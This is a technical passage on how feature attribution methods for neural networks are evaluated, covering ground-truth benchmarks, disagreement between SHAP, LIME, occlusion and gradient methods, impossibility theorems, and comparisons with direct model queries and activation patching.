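For N = 5, the detector tests whether x is greater than 4 and whether it is greater than 5, then subtracts the second result from the first. If x is 5, the result is 1 − 0 = 1. If x is 6, the result is 1 − 1 = 0. Three of these detectors, for the red, green and blue values, recognise a colour, and later layers add up the pixels. The correct attribution follows from this design. Every pixel of the winning colour counts equally towards the answer, every pixel of the other three colours counts equally against it, and the background has no effect.

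Zhang and colleagues scored each map against this answer with F₁, which combines the share of the attribution that is correct with the share of the right answer that the map covers. They set the pass mark at 0.5. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often failed to separate those that counted for the answer from those that counted against it. LIME's result depended on which program divided the image into patches, and it failed with one of the three they tried.

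Integrated gradients and occlusion both failed with the usual black baseline but passed with the background colour as the baseline. The two colours look almost identical, with values of 0 and 20 out of 255. But Zhang and colleagues had designed this network to behave unpredictably on unfamiliar colours, as trained networks often do, and black was one of them. Integrated gradients may therefore have been right to give the background importance, since turning it black really does change the output. The mistake would then be the engineer's choice of baseline, which nobody could detect from the picture.

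Because the researchers knew the right answer, they could also check directly whether removal metrics are valid. They ranked the attribution methods by how well they matched the right answer, then by insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N, a metric similar to faithfulness correlation. The table shows the rank correlation between each metric's ranking and the ranking based on the right answer.

| Network's response to unknown colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
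|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

All three metrics did worse when the network responded unpredictably, which supports the objection that removal tests rely on unfamiliar inputs. Insertion did worst, although Picard and colleagues had found its rankings the most stable on ResNet50. With the unpredictable network, integrated gradients came seventh out of eight when ranked against the true answer but first on both insertion and deletion. Both metrics replaced pixels with black, which was apparently also the baseline for integrated gradients. The correlations are imprecise because they involve so few methods. They were much higher, from 0.94 to 1.00, for another hand-made network that counts white pixels, so the metrics can work when the replacement value is right.

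*XAI-Units* (2025) also pairs hand-made models with generated data, again because equally accurate models can rely on different features. It treats each pair as a unit test, a programming term for a check on one small piece of behaviour. Researchers can use one to see, for example, how a method handles a particular kind of interaction between features.

### Carrying a result over to an unfamiliar task

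The correct answer is most certain for hand-made networks, but these are the least like the networks people want to understand. Zhang and colleagues admit that theirs don't fully resemble trained networks and cover only a few designs. They present the test as a sanity check, which can show that a method fails on at least some networks but can't show that it works on any network outside the test.

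Yang and Kim make a similar argument about BAM. They concede that a method that does well on their pictures may still be wrong about real ones, but they expect a method that fails an easy test to fail harder ones too. This is plausible when a method fails at something every task requires, such as responding to the model at all, but less so when the failure comes from a peculiarity of the test. Grad-CAM was among the best methods on BAM but came last of eight on the hand-made colour network, where the coloured pixels were scattered at random within each patch and Grad-CAM's coarse maps blurred them together. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the answer key to match, Grad-CAM passed, so its failure on scattered pixels is weak evidence of how well it would find a tumour.

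A result is more likely to carry over if the new task resembles the planted one in the things that affected the score. The trigger experiments show that these include the network's design and the signal's position. An engineer studying the retina network can copy its design and use real retinal photographs. But nobody knows what kind of signal the network uses, so the engineer can't tell whether it resembles a planted signal, which is usually a compact object in one place.

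Suppose the network predicts a patient's sex from a slight difference in colour across the whole retina. A standard image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 pixels, so each would supply 0.002% of the evidence. If the signal were a watermark of 500 pixels, each would supply 0.2%, a hundred times as much. A moderately noisy method could easily find the watermark and miss the colour difference. The signal could also be hard to find if it were a comparison, such as whether two blood vessels have similar widths. Neither width would predict anything alone, as in the combined Tetris task.

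Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before anyone analyses the real model, in which developers train models that must use known features and check that their chosen attribution method highlights those features. For the retina network, developers could take retinal photographs with shuffled labels and plant a small spot in one set, a faint tint in another, and a pair of marks that must be compared in a third. A method that missed the tint would be a poor choice for a network that might use one. The dry run would be more convincing if the people who chose the method and its settings didn't know which signals their colleagues had planted, because they won't know which signals the real model uses either.

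Passing would be evidence only about the networks trained for the dry run, and the original network might behave differently. Planting a trigger in a fine-tuned copy of the original would be a closer test, since the copy would still do the original task.

Several benchmarks from 2026 make it easier to try a wider range of signals. The *xaitimesynth* software (Baer, 2026) plants a pattern in a time series, such as a heart trace, and records the pattern's location. This standardises work that each research group had been repeating. A network trained on the data may still use only part of the pattern.

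*AGOP-IxG* (2026) generates tables with 20 columns and calculates the correct attributions from the formula that produced the labels. One task is linear, one uses few features and one involves interactions. The trained network classified about 92% of the test examples correctly on the linear task and 84% on the interaction task, and the benchmark scores attributions only on correctly classified examples. Noise in the labels can account for some of the errors. Still, the network may have learned a different formula from the one that produced the labels, even where both give the same label.

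*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) covers images, time series and tables, and determines the correct answer by intervention, changing a feature and observing the effect. This ties the answer more closely to the model than a record of where the researchers planted the signal does. But the evaluator still has to choose what to replace the feature with, as in a removal test.

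A wider range of planted signals makes a dry run more informative, but it doesn't show how well the results carry over to real tasks. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the methods' rankings on planted signals with those on a real task with known answers. Such a task is hard to find because, as the pointing game showed, outlines of objects in real photographs can't serve as the right answers. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) instead uses geometric shapes pasted onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, but it has to assume that the network relies on the shapes.

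Testing the method on planted signals would help most if the retina network's heatmap highlights one small region, provided the method found small planted signals and didn't highlight small regions when the planted signal was spread out. The test would help less if the heatmap highlights nothing in particular, because the network might be using the whole image, or the method might have missed a kind of signal that nobody thought to plant.

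## Disagreement between attribution methods

An engineer without a planted signal can still run several attribution methods on the same prediction and compare the results. However, the methods can agree and still be wrong, or conflict without any of them being wrong.

Attribution methods often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the sizes of scores from different methods. Instead, they compared the top features, their order, and the signs of their scores.

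### Measuring the disagreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two attributions a and b have in common:

$$\mathrm{FA}(a,b,k) = \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(a) \cap \mathrm{top}_k(b)|}{k}$$

The table lists all six, along with the average score that two random rankings with random signs would get. Those averages depend on the number of features, so the table gives them for two of the study's settings.

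| Measure | What it counts | Chance, top 5 of 7 | Chance, top 11 of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | top features in both lists | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Rank agreement | the same, if also in the same position | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Sign agreement | top features in both lists with the same sign | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Signed rank agreement | the same, if also in the same position | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Rank correlation | similarity of two whole rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
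| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of features that both attributions put in the same order | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The study compared LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. One dataset described 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, such as age and prior convictions. The models predicted whether COMPAS, a commercial algorithm, would rate each defendant high-risk. The other datasets covered German loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

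For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several predictions. Feature agreement was higher than most of the other measures, but each list contained five of the seven features, so even two random lists would share 71% of their features on average. On the news articles, which averaged about 44 words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. The highest feature agreement that Krishna and colleagues mention for these articles is 0.61, between the plain gradient and gradient times input.

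The photographs produced both the strongest and the weakest agreement between methods. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments of each photograph, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001. Part of the difference may come from the number of features, since a photograph has far fewer segments than pixels.

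### How practitioners chose

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations of predictions about the defendants and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the pairs that included it and gradient times input in 7%.

The participants' reasons had little to do with the model. In 33% of cases they preferred a method for its theory or its publication date, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP were the usual tools for tabular data. In another 32% they picked the explanation that matched their intuition. One participant rejected an explanation because it "seems unlikely that all features contributed to a positive classification". Choosing by intuition is again a test of plausibility, which would not help with the retina network. Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own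 work. Half of them had a personal rule of thumb, and about a third had no way of deciding.

### Two right answers to different questions

Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, suppose an AND model and an OR model each take two inputs that are either 0 or 1. The AND model outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and the OR model outputs 1 if at least one is. Both models output 0 at the baseline, (0, 0), and 1 at the input being explained, (1, 1).

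| Score for each feature | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding it alone to the baseline | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Occlusion | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Occlusion measures how much the output drops when one feature is removed. With both features present, removing either one eliminates the AND model's entire output but leaves the OR model's output unchanged. In both models, Shapley values divide the output equally between the two features because they play identical roles. All of these values are exact, so the disagreement does not come from approximation error.

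The attributions are also more useful together than separately. Shapley values are the same for AND and OR, and occlusion gives scores of 0 and 0 both for OR and for a model that ignores both inputs. But only OR has Shapley values of ½ and ½ and occlusion scores of 0 and 0.

A single method can also give different scores for the same input, depending on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey apply integrated gradients to the product x₁x₂, which equals AND when the inputs are 0 or 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores at (1, 1) are ½ and ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), they are 0 and 1, because only the second input differs from the baseline.

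### Methods as approximations over different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a general account of why methods disagree. They show that eight popular methods all approximate the model f near the input x by a simple linear model g, whose weights are the scores:

$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f, g, x, \xi)\big]$$

Here ξ is a random change to the input, and ℓ measures how badly g matches f after that change. The methods differ in the set of changes they consider, which Han and colleagues call the neighbourhood, and in whether g must match the model's outputs or its slopes.

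| Method | Changes to the input |
|---|---|
| Gradient | adding vanishingly small noise |
| SmoothGrad | adding larger noise |
| Gradient times input | scaling all features by a factor just below 1 |
| Integrated gradients | scaling all features by a factor between 0 and 1 |
| Occlusion | removing one feature |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | removing random sets of features, with different weights |

Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation don't fit this scheme.

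Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits a model in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest maximum error that any linear function can achieve over all inputs. That bound is zero for a linear model, so a single explanation can be right everywhere, but for any other model the best explanation is defined only for a specified neighbourhood.

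The theory fits the pattern Krishna and colleagues found in their tabular data on defendants and borrowers. Gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with integrated gradients. In both pairs, one method turns into the other as its neighbourhood shrinks. Pairs that combined a noise-based method with a scaling-based one, such as gradients and integrated gradients, disagreed strongly. Han had worked on both papers, so this wasn't a blind prediction, but the same grouping appeared in new data on life expectancy. The grouping was less clear on the news articles, because all the gradient methods gave similar attributions.

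The life expectancy data also showed why a removal test can't determine which method is best. The methods that scale or remove features did best when Han and colleagues set the lowest-ranked features to zero, but gradients and SmoothGrad did best when they added noise to those features instead. Picard and colleagues found the same dependence on the replacement value in image classifiers.

For continuous data, Han and colleagues recommend methods that return a linear model's own weights, which favours gradients and SmoothGrad. This seems hasty, because in the investment model those weights show where to put the next dollar, but not how much each investment contributed to the total.

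### When a disagreement reveals something about the model

Sarpong and Commey propose that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a definition of absence (the value function), a path and a set of altered inputs. Before reporting a disagreement, a researcher should check that both methods explain the same output and score the same features, then compare their baselines and value functions, then measure how much of the gap comes from approximation. A difference in outputs is easy to overlook. In the earlier example of the handwritten 7, the long stroke raised the raw score for "7" but lowered its probability, so two correct methods could give the stroke opposite signs if one explained the score and the other the probability.

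The rule of comparing only methods that share every setting prevents false alarms, but it is too strict. Two such methods calculate the same quantity, so any gap between them is an error in the calculation. Occlusion and Shapley values try different combinations of features, and in the AND and OR models this difference exposed how the features interact.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge et al., 2026) proves a general version of this. It distinguishes a feature's effect by itself (pure), its Shapley value (partial), and its effect when all other features are present (full), which occlusion measures. If two of these scores treat absent features in the same way, the gap between them is a weighted sum of the feature's interactions with other features, so any gap proves that the feature interacts with at least one of them.

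The other cause of disagreement they identify is dependence between features, which makes conditional scores differ from interventional ones. Their software looks for regions of the data where both causes are weak and the explanations agree. Suppose a model contains the term 3x₁x₂, where x₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Over all the data, the pure effect of x₁ averages to zero, while its full effect is 3x₁x₂. If the software splits the data by x₂, both effects are 3x₁ where x₂ is 1 and −3x₁ where x₂ is −1.

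Herbinger and colleagues applied this to a model of hourly bicycle rentals. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so the effect of the time of day depends on the type of day. One round of splitting left 30% of the original disagreement between pure and full effects, two rounds left 12%, and three left 4%. They note that the method works best when effects change abruptly, because gradual changes can require many regions.

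The two explanations can agree and still miss a feature's effect. Within the region where x₂ is always 1, inputs are compared only with other inputs where x₂ is 1, so both explanations give x₂ a score of zero even though it reverses the effect of x₁. A region containing a single input would produce perfect agreement, but every score would be zero. The software avoids this by requiring at least 20 examples per region in these experiments, but readers still have to treat the region boundaries as part of the explanation.

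### Contradictory maps of one flood

Changing a single setting can reverse what a heatmap seems to show. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) studied a network that finds flood water in satellite radar images, where water looks dark. They altered one patch at a time, in five ways, and measured the effect on the water that the network had detected elsewhere in the image.

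Replacing patches with the darkest value in the data made the land appear more important than the water, probably because the network treated dark patches on land as water. Shuffling the pixels within each patch made the shoreline stand out. Replacing patches with the average colour of land gave results that depended on the scene. Someone who saw only one of these maps could conclude that the network relies on land, on water or on the border between them, depending on the map.

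Replacing the patch with a random value based on its surroundings, or with a patch from another image, produced maps much like those from the average colour of land. Most of the dataset is land, so all three methods usually amount to pasting land over the patch. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for their answer than three methods out of five might suggest.

In three of the five groups of scenes, these similar maps ranked land above water. Schlegel and Hänsch then deleted patches in ranked order, and the network's accuracy hardly fell until the deletions reached the water. They conclude that the maps had missed the decisive evidence. The methods probably made the same error because they share an assumption, though the deletion test may explain part of the result. The maps exclude a patch's effect on the network's output within that patch, but the deletion score seems to include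 it. If so, pasting land over water would lower the score directly, whatever the network relied on elsewhere.

### Equally accurate models with different attributions

The comparisons so far applied different methods to the same model. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) instead applied one method, SHAP, to different models. The study trained four models based on decision trees and one linear model, logistic regression, on 24 datasets. It compared their attributions only on examples that all five models put in the same class, which averaged 68% of examples.

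The rank correlation between two models' attributions was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the linear model, logistic regression. For defendants whom both kinds of model classified as high-risk, prior convictions had the largest attribution in XGBoost, one of the tree models, while age had the largest in logistic regression.

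Some of this gap may come from the software. The tree models' scores came from TreeSHAP, which is exact, and the linear model's came from KernelSHAP, which is approximate. With LIME, which worked the same way for every model, the gap between the two averages shrank from 0.26 to 0.08 on five datasets. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's local linear approximations, but the switch from two SHAP programs to one method may also explain it.

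A follow-up experiment meant to rule out chance differences in training also provides weaker evidence than it appears to. Two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1, but XGBoost makes no random choices at its default settings, so the two models were probably identical. Neural networks trained more than once had an average correlation of only 0.55 with each other.

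The basic finding is still believable, because two models can put the same person in the same class for different reasons. A tree can represent interactions between features, for example, while a linear model can't. The models may also differ in confidence, since probabilities of 51% and 99% count as the same answer here. When two models differ, correct attributions should differ too, as they did for the two horse classifiers.

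Thackshanaramana suggests a reliability score, the average correlation between the attributions of several models that give the same answer, and recommends against reporting any single explanation as definitive when the score is low. This is sensible for conclusions about the world, because if the attributions for equally good models highlight different features, none of them is strong evidence about what causes crime or disease. But a defendant is entitled to know why the model in use gave its answer, and an attribution can be right about that model even if every other model would have relied on different features.

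Results are even harder to interpret when both the model and the method vary. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to diagnose chest X-rays, all with excellent accuracy. They measured how much each network's heatmaps from the middle of training overlapped with those from the end. With LayerCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, InceptionV3 looked more stable than DenseNet201 (0.78 vs. 0.70). With Grad-CAM++, another variant, DenseNet201 looked more stable (0.69 vs. 0.64). They conclude that anyone who claims a model's explanations are stable has to name the method. It's also unclear whether stability is desirable here, because the networks changed between the two points in training, and a faithful heatmap should change if the network starts using different evidence.

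### Whether agreement is evidence of correctness

Agreement between methods is evidence that they are right only if they would probably have disagreed had they been wrong, so the strength of this evidence depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose each of three methods has a 70% chance of identifying the most important of seven features, and is equally likely to pick any of the other six when it is wrong. If the errors are independent, all three are right 34.3% of the time and agree on the same wrong feature less than 0.1% of the time, so a unanimous answer is right 99.8% of the time. If the methods always make the same errors, they always agree, and a unanimous answer is right only 70% of the time.

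Popular methods share many assumptions, so they can agree on a wrong answer. Consider a network that detects a dark spot by computing 1 − x₁, where x₁ is the brightness of one pixel. If the pixel is black, x₁ is 0 and the output is 1. With a black baseline, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion, Shapley values and LIME all give the pixel a score of zero, because replacing black with black changes nothing. The plain gradient is −1, which suggests that the pixel matters, but a majority vote would go against it five to one. With a white baseline, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values would all give the pixel a score of 1.

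Averaging the scores has the same weakness. If m methods have errors with the same variance σ², and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

Averaging six methods cuts the variance to a sixth when ρ = 0, but only to 58% when ρ = 0.5, where no number of methods can get it below half. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the methods share in full, as with the dark spot.

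Even without errors, the average of different methods' attributions may not mean anything. Averaging occlusion and Shapley values gives each feature ¾ in the AND model and ¼ in the OR model. These numbers are neither the change in output when the feature is removed nor the feature's average contribution over all orderings. Averaging the gradient with gradient times input in the investment model would add a rate of return to a sum of money. Averaging is safest for repeated runs of one method that relies on random sampling, such as KernelSHAP, because the sampling errors in separate runs are independent. Averaging ten runs cuts the sampling variance to a tenth but doesn't reduce any error from the baseline.

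Measuring how strongly the errors of different methods are correlated requires knowing some correct answers. Planted signals provide these, so a dry run could record both how often each method succeeds and whether the methods miss the same signals. The correlation might be different for the real signal.

Developers can also train a model to make explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control how much explanations disagree when they train a model. This could improve the explanations, since most methods agree on a linear model and are right about it. But agreement is weaker evidence that explanations are correct once it is a training goal, just as removal scores are weaker evidence for methods built to maximise them.

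### Using disagreement to choose the next test

Disagreement between attribution methods is useful for deciding what to test on the model itself, and these tests require no intuition about the right answer. Suppose an engineer divides a retinal photograph into 196 patches and computes occlusion scores and Shapley values with the same baseline. Two patches, each containing a blood vessel, get occlusion scores near zero but large Shapley values. A model that computes the OR of two features produces this pattern, so it suggests that either vessel is enough for the prediction. If so, overwriting both patches should lower the output much more than overwriting either one alone.

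The engineer can check this by running the network once more with both vessel patches overwritten. The disagreement points to this pair, which would otherwise be hard to pick out from the 19,110 possible pairs. If the output falls sharply, both attributions were right and the network can use either vessel in place of the other. If it doesn't, the Shapley values may have come from too small a sample, or other patches may also be able to replace the vessels. More samples would test the first possibility, and overwriting larger groups of patches would test the second. The engineer should also repeat the test with several replacement values, because the network may react to the overwriting itself.

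Patches on which the methods agree also need some tests. In the dark-spot example, five methods gave the pixel a score of zero, but a single run with that pixel painted white would have shown the output falling from 1 to 0.

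## Whether attributions predict how a model will behave

Painting the dark-spot network's pixel white tests a specific question about how that network behaves. An evaluator can judge an attribution by whether a person can answer such questions from its scores alone. For example, the person might be asked whether the output will rise if a feature rises slightly, or whether a feature has no effect on the output. The evaluator then runs the model a few times to check the answers. This test doesn't require any view about which parts of an image the network should use, so it works as well for retinal images as for images of horses.

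Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that an attribution is a statistic, a short summary of something too complicated to take in whole. Statisticians know which questions the mean and the median each answer, so they don't run benchmarks to find out which is better. Few papers on attribution methods say which questions the scores answer, so users guess. Many assume, for example, that a score of zero means the model ignores the feature.

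### Opposite behaviour behind the same score

When a model f has a single feature t, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, a complete attribution must give the feature a score of f(1) − f(0), because no other feature can share the difference. The models f(t) = t and g(t) = 3t − 2t² both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so both get a score of 1. But g peaks at t = 0.75 and is falling at t = 1, while f is still rising. The table adds two models that both get a score of zero.

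| Model | Score | Slope at t = 1 | Change in output from t = 1 to t = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 1 | 1 | +0.10 |
| 3t − 2t² | 1 | −1 | −0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4t(1 − t) | 0 | −4 | −0.44 |

Someone who sees only the score can't tell whether a small increase in t will raise or lower the output, or whether the model uses t at all. The scores do correctly give the effect of setting t back to 0, which would lower the output of each of the first two models by exactly 1 and leave the outputs of the other two unchanged.

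### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that the same thing can happen with any number of features. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X′)], where X′ is the baseline, or a random draw from several baselines.
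- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

The theorem also needs a rich enough class of possible models, one that includes functions that can bend near the input. Neural networks easily meet this condition. And the baseline has to lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. The proof then runs roughly as follows:

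1. For a sum of one-feature functions, the two properties fix every score: aⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(X′ⱼ)].
2. Pick a feature j and draw two versions of fⱼ that have the same value at xⱼ. One version rises there and the other falls.
3. Bend the two versions further away from xⱼ until they have the same average over the baselines. This doesn't affect what they do near xⱼ.
4. The two resulting models now have the same output and the same score for every feature, but opposite answers to the question.

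Suppose a person looking at the scores predicts a rise with probability p. Since the scores are identical, p is the same for both models. The person is right with probability p about the rising model and 1 − p about the falling one, so they are right at most half the time about at least one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to using attributions to find spurious features, such as the horse watermark, and for recourse, which means advising people how to get a different decision.

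The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It correctly predicts the effect of a tiny increase for all four models in the table. Occlusion isn't complete in general either, but it still fails because the proof needs only sums of one-feature functions, and on those sums occlusion gives the same scores as SHAP with the same baseline.

### Worst cases and typical ones

The main theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that two models can have the same attribution scores but behave in opposite ways, though trained networks may rarely resemble the model whose behaviour the scores wrongly predict.

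How much this matters depends on how often the output changes direction between the baseline and the input. Suppose the output follows k straight segments of equal width, with slopes drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero, and the last segment continues past the input. The score depends on the sum of all k slopes, but the question concerns only the last. The score's sign then matches the last slope's sign with probability

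$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

This is 100% for one segment, 67% for four and 53% for a hundred. A black baseline is far from a photograph, so the slope can change direction many times between them, though real slopes are unlikely to be independent.

In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) respond to the complaint that the known failures of SHAP are artificial. They show that there are arbitrarily many classifiers with yes-or-no inputs whose SHAP scores can mislead people. The failures are therefore not limited to a few examples, but they could still be rare in practice.

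### What someone already knows about the model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, make prior knowledge part of the definition. Let 𝓕 be the set of models that someone considers possible. Seeing the output f(x) narrows 𝓕 to the models with that output, and seeing the explanation narrows it again, to the models that also share the explanation. They call the explanation informative if the second narrowing makes the set less complex as measured by

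$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right]$$

where the xᵢ are random inputs and each σᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. This quantity, the Rademacher complexity, is large if the set always contains some model that fits random labels well. An explanation that merely repeats the output f(x) is perfectly faithful and completely uninformative.

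By this standard, gradients are uninformative if we know only that the model is differentiable. A function can match the required slope in a tiny region around x and behave in any way elsewhere. Gradients become informative if we also know that the slope is bounded and can't change too fast. In the example above, the slope of g changes by 4 per unit of t. That limit and the slope of −1 at t = 1 are enough to prove that lowering t by less than 0.5 will raise the output.

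SHAP scores at an input x depend on much more of the input space than a gradient does, but only through the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with x. A decision tree of unlimited depth can isolate those points in tiny leaves and behave arbitrarily everywhere else, so SHAP is uninformative for such trees, though it is informative for trees with a known maximum depth.

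This is a strong result, since even a slight reduction in complexity would count as informative. But the definition concerns the model's behaviour at random inputs, and a person may care about only one input. The gradient is "uninformative" about differentiable functions in general, yet it gives exactly the effect of a very small change at x on the model's output. Whether an attribution is useful therefore depends on the question as well as on the class of models, and Bilodeau and colleagues agree.

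Günther and colleagues show that a developer can also make a gradient informative by certifying that it is stable, meaning that it changes only slowly within a stated distance of x. Their proof assumes some limit on how steep the model is. But stability can conflict with usefulness. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that no attribution method can in general both give useful advice on changing a decision and vary smoothly with the input. If a model approves any t below −1 or above 1 and rejects everything in between, an applicant at 0.1 should raise t and an applicant at −0.1 should lower it, so their scores need opposite signs. A score that varied smoothly would have to pass through zero, where it would give no direction for changing t. They suggest returning a set of attributions instead, which here could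 include both directions.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) studies rankings of correlated features. In one experiment, the order of two features by SHAP score flipped about half the time at every level of correlation. The two features had equal effects on the outcome, so I would expect this whether or not they were correlated.

### Replies to the theorems

The Mindful Modeler blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* argues that an attribution method that misleads in some scenarios may still be worth using, just as a toaster that once gave its owner an electric shock is still worth having. The post concedes that nobody can measure the net benefit without a representative sample of real uses.

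The post's better argument is that SHAP works as expected on additive models, where plotting a feature's scores for many inputs reproduces the feature's curve. This is true even for the awkward model g. With a baseline of 0, the score is 1.08 at t = 0.9 and 1 at t = 1, so comparing the two shows that the output falls. The theorem rules out inferring this from one score, but not from several. In this example, however, the scores are just the model's outputs, so comparing them amounts to running the model at several inputs. The post also acknowledges that scores are harder to interpret when features interact.

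Another reply is to change the baseline. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) computes SHAP scores against counterfactual inputs, which get a different decision from the model. For a rejected loan applicant, those would be similar applicants whom the model approves. The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question, so it may not apply when the baseline is nearby. With a baseline of 0.9, the feature's score is 0.1 for f and −0.08 for g, and both signs are now correct.

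*Prospector Heads* (2024) describes a method designed without completeness so that the theorem would not apply to it. This doesn't prove that the method works, since random scores aren't complete either.

The most practical reply is to publish the missing information along with the scores. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes a card that states in plain language what a person may conclude from an explanation. In its example, which uses a decision tree trained on German credit data, the card says that a rejected applicant should open a savings account and save 100 marks. It also says that this will work with any larger sum, but only as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, a condition few applicants would have guessed, and that a new job might also change the result. For SHAP, the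 cards report how stable the scores are and whether they relate to the prediction at all. The scores can relate to it only if the features don't interact strongly.

### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once someone has defined the task, they can answer the question by running the model repeatedly, which can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

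For the one-feature example, one extra run at t = 1.1 is enough, but questions about a whole neighbourhood take more runs. Suppose a doctor wants to know how often a small rise in blood pressure raises a patient's predicted risk when the other measurements also vary a little. Each random variation takes two runs, one with the rise and one without. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, 185 variations are enough to estimate how often this happens to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 are enough to estimate it to within one point. These numbers don't depend on how many features the model has.

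Direct queries also have limits. They require access to the model, and the altered inputs may be unlike anything in its training data, as in a removal test. Most importantly, someone has to know which changes to test, since nobody can check every combination of patches in a retinal photograph. An attribution can therefore still suggest which patches to test, even when it can't be trusted to predict the result.

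Researchers who study the internals of neural networks already use fast estimates alongside exact measurements. In activation patching, they replace one internal activation with its value from a different run and measure the change in output. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate that change for many components at once, which takes much less compute. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) combines the two by measuring a few effects exactly and using the errors in the estimates of those effects to correct the remaining estimates.

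How well the estimates match measured effects can vary widely between networks. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two in two models that control robots and found a correlation of 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5. The estimates alone don't show how accurate they are for a given network, so it is worth measuring a few effects exactly before relying on the rest of the estimates.

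*reward-lens* (2026) found that attributions agreed poorly with patching effects in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Across 64 components, the rank correlation between the two never exceeded 0.3 in six comparisons, and it was negative in three. They differ because attribution measures how much a component adds to the final score, while patching measures whether the score stays high without that component. The paper recommends attribution for exploration and patching for causal claims.

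### SHAP on the features of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature stands for something recognisable, but they usually have no independent way of knowing what it does. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tests whether SHAP scores predict the effects of changing these features.

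1. They ran sentences from film reviews through GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and used a sparse autoencoder to express the activations at one layer as 32,768 features.
2. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these features whether a review was positive.
3. They computed each feature's SHAP score for the probe's output and averaged it over 2,000 sentences.
4. They increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how far its preference shifted between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

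The table shows rank correlations between scores and measured effects for 116 features. The size column uses absolute values, and the direction column uses signed values.

| Scores | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP, neural network probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, neural network probe | 0.28 | −0.05 |
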